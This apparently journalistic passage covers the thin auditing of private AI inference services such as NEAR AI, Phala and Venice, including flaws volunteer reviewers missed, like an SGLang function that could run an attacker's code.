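Logs and published code help only if somebody examines them competently. For the smaller services, Miller knows of only one professional audit, a 2025 audit of the software underlying both NEAR AI's and Phala's systems, and knows of no reward programme that covers private inference. Volunteers do most of the checking. teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI's service, had reviewed every version of NEAR AI's software since July. In August, it noted that the control functions in SGLang required no password, but it missed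 the function that could run an attacker's code and the flaw in NEAR AI's own software that let outside requests reach that function. Four volunteer reviews since March, including Miller's own, had missed the flaw in Venice's encryption.
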